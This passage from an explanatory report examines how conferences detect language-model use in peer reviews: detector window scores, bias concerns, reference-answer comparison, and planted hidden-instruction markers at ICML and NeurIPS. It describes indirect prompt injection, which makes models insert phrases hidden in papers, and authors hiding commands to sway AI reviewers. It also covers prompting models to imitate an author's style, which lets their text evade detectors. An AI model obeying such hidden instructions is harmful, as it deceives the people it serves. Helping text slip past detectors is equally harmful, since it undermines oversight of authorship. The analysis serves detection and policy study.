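A paper can get that score even if a model wrote only a third of it. Suppose a 3,000-word paper contains ten model-written paragraphs of 100 words each, spread evenly. If the detector divides the paper into ten 300-word windows and flags any window that contains one of these paragraphs, the paper scores 100%. With thirty 100-word windows, the same paper could score 33%. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with shorter windows.

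| Window length | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Shorter windows give the detector less evidence, so the fall at the top of the scale does not prove that most of these papers were mixed. The chairs generated ten papers with ChatGPT, and all ten scored 100% with the normal windows. With 100-word windows, none scored 100%, although seven still scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, the average score was 61.8%.

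The chairs chose 100-word windows and rejected 178 papers, normally without appeal. They rejected 77 for scoring at least 90% and 79 for scoring at least 80% alongside another warning sign, such as a second rejected paper by one of the authors. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. Authors of a further 123 papers, which scored between 80% and 90%, could appeal with evidence. (The chairs' figures do not quite fit together, because 12.7% of the submissions would be about 123 papers scoring at least 90%, not 77.)

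Critics objected that the conference had not calibrated the detector for this use. One critic ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and reported scores of 24% to 69%, but acknowledged that this did not prove AI authorship. Nobody can tell whether the scores are errors without knowing how the chairs wrote those papers.

As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, written before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher with the normal windows. That is reassuring, but it is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969 submissions. This control also did not cover copy-editing by a model, which the rule permitted, so the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages in various permitted ways. Pangram flagged none of them, but if the true flag rate for a given kind of editing were 3%, ten passages would produce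 no flags about three-quarters of the time.

The chairs acted only when Pangram had flagged at least half of a paper's windows, so a 3% error rate per window can still produce few false accusations. If a paper has ten windows of permissibly polished text, each with an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more false flags is about 1 in 185,000.

However, errors within one paper may not be independent. If 3% of authors have a style that Pangram mistakes for a model's in almost every window, 3% of polished papers will fail no matter how many windows they have, which would be a common-cause failure. Saha and colleagues raise this possibility but note that they cannot settle it with their data, because most of their reviews fit in a single window.

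The chairs' main defence is that authors should bear the burden of proof. They concede that authors who used AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from authors who broke the rule, but argue that the research community should not be burdened with drawing finer distinctions. An author who appealed had to supply a version history showing that the paper's substance existed before any model edited it. Authors are best able to show this, but most of those whose papers the chairs rejected had no ordinary way to present such evidence, including the 22 whose papers might have scored only a little over 50%.

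### Writers whose first language is not English

Early detectors were biased against non-native English writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Several of the detectors used predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more predictable words.

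Newer tests of Pangram have not reproduced the bias. The company reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including some by English learners. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) calls this result suspect because a perfect score often means that the test texts were also in the training data. Emily wrote it after a journalist alleged that a model had generated a story that won the Caine Prize for African writing. She is more concerned that detectors make racism look objective and that Black authors face impossible demands to prove that their work is their own.

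She also objects to claims of "accuracy" that cover only one kind of error. For example, Pangram advertises 99.8% accuracy on text from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that test contained only AI-generated text, so a program that labelled everything as AI would have scored 100%.

The blogger Cremieux tested the claim that detectors mistake careful African English for a model's. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024, and then a rapidly growing share of later ones. If the magazine's English caused the flags, Pangram should have flagged the older articles too. The same doubt about training data applies, but conference reviews support the same conclusion. Reviewers come from many countries, and Pangram classed almost none of their reviews from before ChatGPT as AI.

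Non-native writers may still face more false accusations because of the tools they use. To imitate reviewers who write in their own language and use machine translation, Saha and colleagues translated English reviews into another language with one program and back with a second. When the other language was Chinese, Pangram classed 1.1% or 4.5% of the results as AI, depending on which program came first. Polishing has a similar effect. If half the reviewers in one country polish their reviews and only a tenth do so in another, a detector that flags 3% of polished reviews will wrongly flag five times as many reviewers per thousand in the first country, even if it treats every text alike.

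### How close can model text come to human text?

Detection depends on a difference between human and model text, and there is a mathematical limit on what any detector can do as that difference shrinks. Take any set of possible texts, and compare the share of model-written texts that fall in it with the share of human ones that do. Let $D$ be the largest gap for any set, which statisticians call the total variation distance. A detector flags one particular set, so

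$$\text{true positive rate} \leq \text{false positive rate} + D$$

If $D$ fell to 0.1, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of human reviews could catch at most 10.1% of model-written ones. If $D$ were zero, no detector could do better than flagging reviews at random. Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out this kind of limit in 2023.

Model writing is easier to detect in longer texts because small differences in style accumulate. Suppose a phrase occurs in 60% of a model's sentences and 50% of a person's, independently from one sentence to the next. If an overseer flags 20-sentence reviews with 17 or more occurrences, they will wrongly flag 0.13% of human reviews and catch only 1.6% of model-written ones. With 1,000 sentences and a threshold of 550, they will wrongly flag about 0.1% of human reviews and catch 99.9% of model-written ones. The same effect lets researchers estimate a model's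 share of a whole conference's reviews from the frequency of a few adjectives it favours, but a single page from one expert provides much less evidence.

Text that a model writes from a plain prompt is still far from the limit. In Epoch AI's test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short prompts, and Pangram identified all of them and flagged no human passages. $D$ must therefore be close to 1 for such text.

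The difference is easy to narrow, though. Epoch AI also gave each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with miss rates of 24% to 29%, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. An expert could do the same in minutes by giving a model a few of their old reports. A better detector might catch more of these imitations, since the failures of existing detectors do not show that the texts are impossible to detect.

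### Who supplied the content

Correctly detecting that a model wrote a review doesn't show whether the judgment came from the model or a person. Pangram classified as AI 92.6% of reviews that a model wrote from a person's key points, nearly the same share as for reviews written with no human input. A detector would probably give a review the same label whether the reviewer spent a day finding the flaw in a proof and then asked a model to write it up, or uploaded the paper and copied the model's answer.

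A review's wording can hint at whether a model added content. As Saha and colleagues loosened their polishing prompts, models added more new material to the reviews, and Pangram classified more of them as AI. But the commercial detectors also flagged roughly 3% of the carefully polished reviews, and the researchers found no new technical content in those reviews to explain the flags. The hint is therefore too unreliable to use against an individual.

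A detector also cannot catch a reviewer who adopts a model's verdict but writes the review unaided, or a forecaster who submits only a number. In these cases, an overseer looking for a model's influence has to compare the judgment itself with what a model would have concluded.

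## Can an overseer reconstruct what a model would have said?

An overseer who suspects that a model supplied an expert's judgment can give a model the same task and compare the expert's judgment with the model's response, called a reference answer. For a peer review, the model gets the same manuscript and instructions. Because the overseer compares conclusions, this can in principle work even if the expert wrote the review in their own words. In tests, it detects most reviews that a model wrote from scratch. It seldom shows whether a particular expert used a model, because good experts and good models often find the same flaws.

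### The Anchor method

Yu and colleagues call their version of this comparison Anchor. It has five steps:

1. Give a model the manuscript and a simple, generic request for a review. The result is the anchor review.
2. Use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to convert the anchor review and the submitted review into vectors $a$ and $b$.
3. Calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

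$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

4. Flag the submitted review if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which Yu and colleagues set with the same false positive targets as for the open-source detectors.
5. Repeat with anchor reviews from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, and flag the submitted review if any of the three comparisons exceeds the threshold.

Real vectors contain over a thousand numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the anchor review becomes (2, 1, 2), one submitted review becomes (3, 1, 2) and another becomes (1, 3, 0). Their similarities to the anchor review are 11/(3 × 3.74), or 0.98, and 5/(3 × 3.16), or 0.53. With a threshold of 0.9, Anchor would flag only the review that scored 0.98.

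| Model that wrote the review | Caught at a 0.1% target | Caught at a 0.5% target | Caught at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 83.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 80.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72.5% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 13.6% | 28.5% | 36.8% |

On new reviews, the false positive rates were close to the targets, at 0.1% to 0.2% for the strictest one. At that setting, Anchor caught nearly four times as many of GPT-4o's reviews as Binoculars, the best of the 18 open-source detectors. It did far worse on Llama's reviews, of which Binoculars caught 98.4%. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude had also written the anchor reviews, so for their reviews the overseer had in effect guessed the right model. Qwen and Llama had not written any, and Anchor did best on Qwen's reviews and worst on Llama's. So an overseer can't assume that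 a reference answer from one model will resemble the work of another.

An older method, DNA-GPT, also generates a text for comparison, but without the manuscript. It cuts the suspect text in half, has a model continue the first half, and measures how many short word sequences the continuation shares with the real second half. The model can imitate a review's tone, but it can't find a flaw in an experiment that the first half never mentions. DNA-GPT therefore tests whether a model would have written a similar text, not whether one that had read the paper would have made the same criticisms. It was one of the 18 detectors, and it caught fewer than 1% of the commercial models' reviews at the 1% target.

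Anchor appears to respond partly to whether a person or a model came up with a review's points. Yu and colleagues condensed 500 human reviews into bullet points and had GPT-4.1 write full reviews from the bullet points alone. At the strictest setting, Anchor flagged only 5.8% of these. When GPT-4o edited human reviews, Anchor flagged 1.9% after extensive editing but 60.8% after the heaviest editing. The edited reviews resembled the originals less as the editing got heavier, so the model may have replaced some of the reviewers' points with its own, but an overseer could not tell whether it had from the final text alone.

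### Comparing points instead of whole reviews

A single vector for a whole review mixes its subject, wording and criticisms, so two reviews can score as similar without raising the same problem. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compares individual claims instead. It uses a model to split the review into claims, discards those that only restate the paper, and finds the most similar claim to each remaining one in three reference reviews of the same paper. The average similarity of these matches was the most informative of the classifier's nine features, four of which measure how predictable the wording is.

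Model-written reviews had a median score of about 0.73 on this average, and human reviews about 0.64. Human reviews that a model had polished also scored about 0.64, as one would expect if polishing doesn't change the points a review makes. But the gap is small enough that three of a review's ten points could account for it. If those three matched the references at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the average would rise by 0.09. The reviewer could have copied them from a model, or they could be obvious flaws that anyone would mention.

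Sem-Detect caught 76.0% of fully generated reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 60.6% for EditLens (the research version of Pangram's detector) and 54.1% for Anchor. The test set contains only about 600 human reviews, so 0.1% is less than one review. The margins of uncertainty are 11 percentage points for Sem-Detect and 16 for EditLens, so it is unclear which of the two catches more.

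The benefit of comparing content is clearer with polished reviews. When Duarte and colleagues counted these as human, Binoculars and several other detectors that rely on wording did barely better than chance. Given one fully generated review and one human or polished review, Anchor scored the generated one higher about 98% of the time, and Sem-Detect 99%. RADAR, a wording-based detector trained to resist paraphrasing, did so 97% of the time, so a detector can handle polishing without reference answers.

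EditLens classed 24% of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 submissions as fully AI-generated, while Sem-Detect classed 5% that way. Sem-Detect misses about a third of the reviews generated by models it was not trained on, but correcting for that raises its figure only to about 8%. Many of the reviews that EditLens classed as generated may therefore contain points that the reference models did not produce. A person may have supplied those points, or a newer model may have generated them. Nobody knows how these reviewers worked, so the comparison can't show which detector was more accurate.

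### Overlap between assisted and unassisted reviews

Saha and colleagues covered a wider range of possible answers and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They generated 45 reference reviews for each paper, using three models, three prompts and five runs of each combination. On average, a review's similarity to these references rose steadily with the level of assistance, from fully human reviews to those generated from a basic prompt. But many polished reviews scored the same as fully generated ones.

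They then trained a classifier on the 45 similarity scores, using three measures of similarity. The table shows the share of each kind of review that the classifier labeled as AI-generated.

| What the classifier compared | Generated, basic prompt | Model text from human points | Polished | Fully human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reviews | 98.5% | 90.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| 40-word passages | 98.7% | 93.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
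| Key points | 98.8% | 88.9% | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Comparing key points did not stop polished reviews from being wrongly flagged. Pangram, which uses no reference answers, wrongly flagged fewer polished reviews and fewer fully human ones. Results also depended heavily on the embedding model. With one designed for scientific text, comparing 40-word passages wrongly flagged 21% of fully human reviews.

These results conflict less with those of Yu and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. At its strictest setting, Anchor wrongly flags about 0.1% of human reviews and misses roughly 40% of reviews generated by the commercial models. Saha and colleagues' classifier catches nearly all generated reviews but wrongly flags 2% to 4% of fully human ones. Anchor also rarely flagged reviews that a model wrote from a person's key points, while the classifier nearly always did. One likely reason is that Saha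 and colleagues gave the model the paper as well, so it could add its own criticisms.

### When the expert and the model are both right

A judgment that resembles a model's is weak evidence that the expert used one, because unaided experts often agree with models. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models review 1,404 conference submissions. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. An overseer comparing a reviewer's scores with a model's would therefore see roughly this much agreement even if the reviewer had worked unaided.

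Together, the eight models found 53% to 67% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers raised. So with enough reference answers, most of an unaided reviewer's criticisms may match something a model has written. A criticism that none of the models makes is more informative than a match, and it is evidence that the reviewer worked unaided.

The overseer therefore needs to compare the reviewer with experts who worked without a model. Yu and colleagues did this by using reviews written before ChatGPT to set their thresholds. These thresholds control the error rate across many papers, but not for each paper. If a paper has one glaring flaw, every competent reviewer will mention it, and their reviews will resemble the model's more than usual.

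Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how often human reviewers repeat one another. A model listed the criticisms in each review, then grouped those that identified the same problem in the same part of the paper. For reviews with sets of problems $G_A$ and $G_B$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{\min(|G_A|,|G_B|)}$$

If one reviewer raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. At ICLR the average overlap was 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. When other models listed and grouped the problems in a sample of reviews, the average ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, so an overseer must use the same procedure for the suspect review and the comparison group.

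Overlap also rose between reviews that a detector had not flagged, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have used a model in a way that left no trace in the wording. If so, recent reviews are no longer a reliable sample of unaided work, and the overseer would need reviews written before 2023 or by experts who worked under supervision.

### How much a shared point proves

A shared point is strong evidence only if unaided experts rarely raise it. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

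$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{chance that a model-written review raises the point}}{\text{chance that an unaided expert raises the point}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the point is no evidence either way. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Point that appears in the reference answers | Model-written reviews that raise it | Unaided experts who raise it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
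| The paper omits the standard comparison | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Two figures in an appendix contradict each other | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| The paper lacks an experiment that it in fact contains | 30% | 0.2% | 150 |

An overseer multiplies the ratio by the odds that a model wrote the review, as estimated before seeing the point. If the base rate is 20%, those odds are 1 to 4. The missing comparison then raises the probability that a model wrote the review to only 25%, while the contradictory figures raise it to 83% and the mistaken complaint to 97%. With a base rate of 2%, the contradictory figures would raise it to only 29%.

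Research by Ghosh and colleagues, which Gusev cites, allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for a weakness taken from a paper's appendix. Models drew more than half of the weaknesses they reported from appendices. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share was 11.3% in 2026 and 27.6% in 2027. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 4.4 if the overseer uses the 2026 reviews as the baseline, but could be as low as 1.8 with the 2027 reviews. If the increase came from reviewers who used models, the 2027 baseline makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

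An overseer can also exaggerate the evidence by searching for a match. Suppose the reference answers contain fifteen rare points, each with the same chances as the contradictory figures in the table. An unaided expert has a 26% chance of raising at least one of them, and a model-written review almost certainly will, so finding at least one match has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with 20 for a single point chosen in advance. Finding exactly one match is evidence against a model-written review, which would typically contain about six. An unaided expert would raise exactly one 23% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model-written review. But an expert who borrowed a single idea from a model would look just like an unaided one.

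Multiplying the ratios for several points can be equally misleading, because an expert who notices one point may be more likely to notice another. Suppose unaided experts raise each of two points 2% of the time and model-written reviews raise each 40% of the time, so each point has a ratio of 20. If half of the unaided experts who raise one point also raise the other, perhaps because both require checking the same appendix, they raise both 1% of the time. If model-written reviews raise the points independently, they contain both 16% of the time. The correct ratio is then 16, whereas multiplying gives 400.

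*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers some support for treating the points in a model's review as independent. It tested AI reviewing systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors, and whether a system caught one error barely predicted whether it would catch another in the same paper. Human experts may well differ, since someone who checks one calculation carefully is likely to check the next.

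The hardest number to obtain is how often unaided experts raise a particular rare point. Even if an institution paid 30 supervised experts to review the paper and none raised it, the true rate could still be almost 10%. If 40% of model-written reviews raise the point, the overseer could then defend a likelihood ratio of only about 4. A mistaken point is more useful as evidence, because the overseer can check the paper and see that there was no good reason to raise it. But even a shared mistake isn't proof, since two people can misread the same ambiguous sentence.

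### What blurs the reference answer

An overseer usually doesn't know which model the expert might have used, and models differ considerably. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. The strictest gave an average of 3.95, a borderline rejection, and the most generous gave 8.43, close to acceptance. They also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. The systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* caught similar numbers of planted errors but not the same ones. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 means both caught exactly the same errors.

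Gusev notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, citing Guo (2026), that the content of critiques differs between versions of a model as well as between model families. An overseer who investigates a review a year later may therefore need a version that its developer has withdrawn.

Duarte and colleagues' results suggest that an unfamiliar model hinders detection more than an unfamiliar prompt does. Sem-Detect correctly identified 91% of generated reviews when it had been trained on the same models and prompts, 67% when the models were new, and 65% when the prompts were new as well. Most of its mistakes favoured the reviewer, because it tended to class uncertain cases as polished human work.

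Texts from the same model share patterns, so a reference answer that closely matches the suspect review might reveal which model the expert used. Duarte and colleagues avoided comparing a generated review with references from the same model because this would have inflated the similarity. That extra similarity would help an overseer, but only if the references include one from the model the expert used.

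A model's answer is harder to reconstruct when the expert gave the model private material. A reviewer might give it their own notes on a failed attempt to repeat an experiment, and a consultant might upload interviews with a client's staff. The model's answer would then contain points that no reference answer generated by the overseer could, and the overseer might take them as signs of unaided work. A single prompt also can't reproduce the result of an expert questioning a model over twenty messages.

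Even with the right model and prompt, the answer can change from one run to the next. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for little more than 30%. The variation was small, although Voss treats it as a serious failure. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

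Consistency also varies by model in other kinds of assessment. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), where models graded solutions to open research problems, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

A matching score is weak evidence of model use, more because few scores are possible than because the model's score varies between runs. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 in eight runs out of ten, and 40% of unaided reviewers also give it a 6. A reviewer's 6 then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the reviewer having copied the model's score. If the model gave a 6 every time, the ratio would rise only to 2.5.

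Variation between runs has a larger effect on the written points. If a model raises a particular criticism in 40% of its reviews, a single reference answer will omit it 60% of the time, but five will all omit it only 8% of the time. The overseer can also use repeated runs to estimate how often the model raises each point, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. However, each additional run makes a coincidental match with an unaided expert's points more likely, so the overseer must compare the unaided experts' reviews with the same full set of reference answers.

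## Can planted markers or records of the work show it?

A planted marker gives stronger evidence that an expert used a model than writing style or a reference answer, because the institution sets the risk of a false accusation. However, it misses most experts who use a model. Work records can help identify some of them, but are easier to misread and more intrusive.

### How a marker gets into a review

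Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The organiser draws up a list of phrases and picks one at random for each paper.
2. The organiser hides an instruction in the paper's file, such as "Start your review with" followed by the phrase. A model that reads the file receives the instruction, but a person looking at the page does not see it.
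3. When a review arrives, the organiser checks whether it contains the phrase chosen for that paper.

The full account of the method, *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, covers three kinds of marker.

| Marker | How the organiser makes it | Possible markers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | Picks one option for each of five positions, as in "This paper explores the key aspect" | 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 |
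| Technical term | Picks from the rarest keywords in a conference's papers | 1,000 |
| Invented citation | Combines a common American surname with a year from 2014 to 2024 | 9,999 × 11 = 109,989 |

The researchers tested how reliably GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the instructions, mostly on 100 conference papers at a time. With the most reliable way of hiding the instruction, the models included invented citations in 98.6% of their reviews on average. The rate was 80% to 96% for openings, depending on the model, and 45% to 95% for technical terms. On 52 grant proposals, GPT-4o included the invented citation 89% of the time.

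Other ways of hiding the instruction were less reliable. With one of them, o1-mini inserted the citation every time, but Gemini did so only 3% of the time. The four models tested here are also now old, so an organiser has to test the markers on current models shortly before using them.

The method also relies on a weakness called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a document as if its user had written them. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, so developers have good reason to fix it. If they succeed, the markers will stop appearing.

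### Why writing style does not matter

A detector may repeatedly and wrongly flag the same reviewer because their style resembles a model's. A planted marker avoids this because the organiser chooses it at random.

Suppose a reviewer begins every review with "This paper addresses the problem", which is one of the 1,200 openings. The organiser picks each paper's opening without regard to what anyone will write, so this reviewer has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching it on each paper. No other way of opening a review has a higher chance of matching, and a reviewer who never uses any of the 1,200 openings has none. The organiser can establish this limit without a sample of human writing, and it still holds if people start to write more like models.

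The risk of a false flag is higher when a marker can appear anywhere, because a review may contain several phrases from the list. If a human review contains $v$ of the $|W|$ phrases, the chance that the organiser picked one of them is $v/|W|$. Real conference reviews contained 4.6 to 4.7 of the 1,000 technical terms on average, which gives a chance of nearly 0.5%. The test for a single review therefore ignores any review with more than $k$ phrases from the list, which keeps the chance of a false flag at or below $k/|W|$. With 1,000 terms, setting $k$ at 10 caps this chance at 1%.

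The guarantee assumes that whoever wrote the review did not know the marker. If a reviewer finds the hidden instruction and quotes it in a complaint, the review will match the marker even if they did not use a model.

### Ten thousand reviews at once

A risk of 1 in 1,200 is small for one review but not for a whole conference. In the worst case, if 10,000 people each began their review with one of the 1,200 openings, about eight would match their paper's marker by chance. Only 1.2% of real ICLR reviews began with one of them, which lowers the expected number of chance matches to about 0.1. The conference would still have roughly a 10% chance of accusing at least one innocent person.

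Organisers who want a stronger safeguard can limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false flag in the whole pool. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. If the organiser accepts a 1% risk for 10,000 reviews, each review is allowed a risk of one in a million. But a review that begins with any opening on the list has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the planted one. This is far above the limit, so the organiser can't flag anyone, even a reviewer whose first five words match the planted ones exactly. With the much longer list of citations, the correction would still rule out every flag in a pool of more than 1,099 reviews. The Holm-Bonferroni method, a refinement, starts from the same limit and fails for the same reason.

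Dividing the risk equally is wasteful, because most human reviews contain no phrase from the list and cannot match. The researchers' test allocates the risk according to what the reviews contain:

1. Without looking at which marker belongs to which paper, count every occurrence of a listed phrase. Let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if review $i$ contains phrase $j$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Each occurrence has a $1/|W|$ chance of being a match, so the expected number of chance matches is the number of occurrences divided by $|W|$. Check that this is no more than the permitted risk $\alpha$:

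$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i,j}X_{ij}\leq\alpha$$

3. If it is too high, set aside the reviews that contain the most listed phrases, or the phrases that occur in the most reviews, until the total is low enough. Nobody can then be flagged on the basis of these reviews or phrases.
4. Only now look up the markers, and flag each remaining review that contains its own.

The chance of at least one false flag cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds only if the organiser sets reviews aside before looking up the markers. Otherwise, the organiser could set aside only reviews that had not matched.

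This test can still lose power if the list is short. With 1,200 openings and a permitted risk of 1%, at most 12 occurrences can remain in the pool. Occurrences in model-written reviews also count toward this limit, so even if 100 of those reviews contain their planted opening, the test can flag at most 12. With 109,989 citations, the limit is 1,099.

The researchers tested this on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 and 28,028 from ICLR 2024, for which nobody had planted these markers. They added 100 model-written reviews containing the markers to each set.

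| Marker | Permitted risk of any false flag | Caught among the 2021 reviews | Caught among the 2024 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 0.1% | 92% | 92% |
| Opening words | 5% | 44% | 24% |
| Opening words | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| Technical term | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Technical term | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The test wrongly flagged none of the 38,050 conference reviews in any of these trials. The test for single reviews, by contrast, wrongly flagged about 48 of the 2021 reviews when the markers were technical terms and the permitted risk was 5% per review. Models had helped write some of the 2024 reviews, but those reviews were still a fair control because any match had to be a coincidence. A detector's false positive rate is much harder to check because that requires reviews that people are known to have written alone.

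The catch rates apply only to reviews in which a model had inserted the marker. Including reviews in which a model ignored the instruction would lower them.

### ICML's enforcement in 2026

ICML used planted markers to enforce a ban on model use among reviewers who had agreed to it. Agarwal and colleagues report that the conference compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. It then hid an instruction in the paper for any model reading it to include both phrases in its review.

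Requiring a second phrase makes a chance match far less likely. Suppose each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban happened to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. If one phrase were enough for a flag, about 2.5 reviews would match by chance. But the dictionary contains more than 14 billion possible pairs, and eight phrases form only 28, so the chance that even one of these reviews would contain both of its paper's phrases is about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same probability of wrongly flagging at least one review, but they did not publish the calculation.

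A person also inspected every flagged review to make sure the reviewer was not reporting the hidden instruction. The conference did not use general detectors of AI text.

ICML found the markers in 795 reviews by 506 people and deleted those reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had markers in more than half of their reviews, so the conference removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted their other reviews too. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because a reciprocal reviewer for each paper had broken the ban. Reciprocal reviewers review for the conference in connection with their own submissions.

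Of the 506 reviewers caught, 398 had violations that led to the rejection of papers. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote in the organisers' statement that all 506 were connected with the rejected papers. On 26 March they corrected the number to 398 and explained that the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

### What a hit proves, and what a miss does not

If a review contains both planted phrases and a human check rules out that the reviewer was quoting them, a model almost certainly read the paper and wrote some of the review. That is enough to prove a violation of a total ban on model use, but like a detector's flag, it does not prove that the model supplied the judgment. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

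A marker found in a review is harder to interpret when the rules permit some uses of a model. ICML took no action over the markers found in reviews written under its permissive rule. An editor would have to ask such reviewers to find out whether they had reached their views independently.

The absence of a marker is weak evidence that a reviewer worked alone. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the planted instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can also avoid the method without difficulty. The conference's anonymous survey suggests that the markers missed most of the reviewers who broke the ban. They still caught 506 reviewers, probably the less careful ones, even though the method was publicly known for almost all of the review period.

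### The dispute over NeurIPS's hidden instructions

In 2026, NeurIPS also planted hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. It let reviewers use chatbots for background research but banned them from uploading papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers found the instructions and objected.

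Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He noticed hidden instructions in the first, assumed its authors had planted them and recommended rejection. He withdrew that judgment after finding instructions in a second paper and reading an online discussion of them. Auer worries that other reviewers may have penalised authors for instructions that the conference had planted.

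His suspicion was reasonable, because authors had done this before. Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* cites a Nikkei report that papers from 14 universities in eight countries contained hidden commands intended to influence AI reviewers. One author, at South Korea's KAIST, called the commands inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another, at Japan's Waseda University, justified them as a defence against "lazy reviewers using AI". A reviewer who finds hidden text cannot easily tell whether an author put it there to get a favourable review or an organiser put it there to detect model use.

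The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that they reply to every reviewer who reports the instructions and ask them not to penalise the paper. That does not protect authors from a reviewer who lowers a score without reporting anything. The conference could have reduced this risk by telling all reviewers in advance that it might plant hidden text. It would probably have caught fewer people after such a warning, but ICML's experience suggests that it would still have caught many.

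Auer complains more broadly that the conference set "a trap that presumes bad faith" and so damaged the trust on which reviewing depends. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who helped to develop the method and led ICML's effort, replied that it is "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". He said people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. Shah is not a neutral judge of the method's popularity, but careless reviewing also damages trust, and authors who receive careless reviews cannot prove the carelessness themselves.

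Two of the phrases NeurIPS used were "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", and a person could easily write the second. That is harmless if the conference drew each paper's phrases at random from a long list. If it planted the same phrases in every paper, the risk of a false flag would depend on how people write, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, though the phrases within it may have varied. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective. They could have published the length of the list and the chance of a false flag without revealing any paper's phrases, as ICML did.

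Institutions in South Korea may not be allowed to use this method. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists new South Korean guidelines that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI. It is not clear whether the ban covers organisers' markers or only prompts that authors hide to manipulate reviews. Edaily's *“AI가 쓴 연구라도 책임은 연구자”…국가R&D에 AI 윤리 가이드* (2026) reports that the country's science ministry also issued ethics guidelines for AI in state-funded research that September, which make researchers responsible for their final results even when AI helped to produce them.

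### Draft histories, logs and timing

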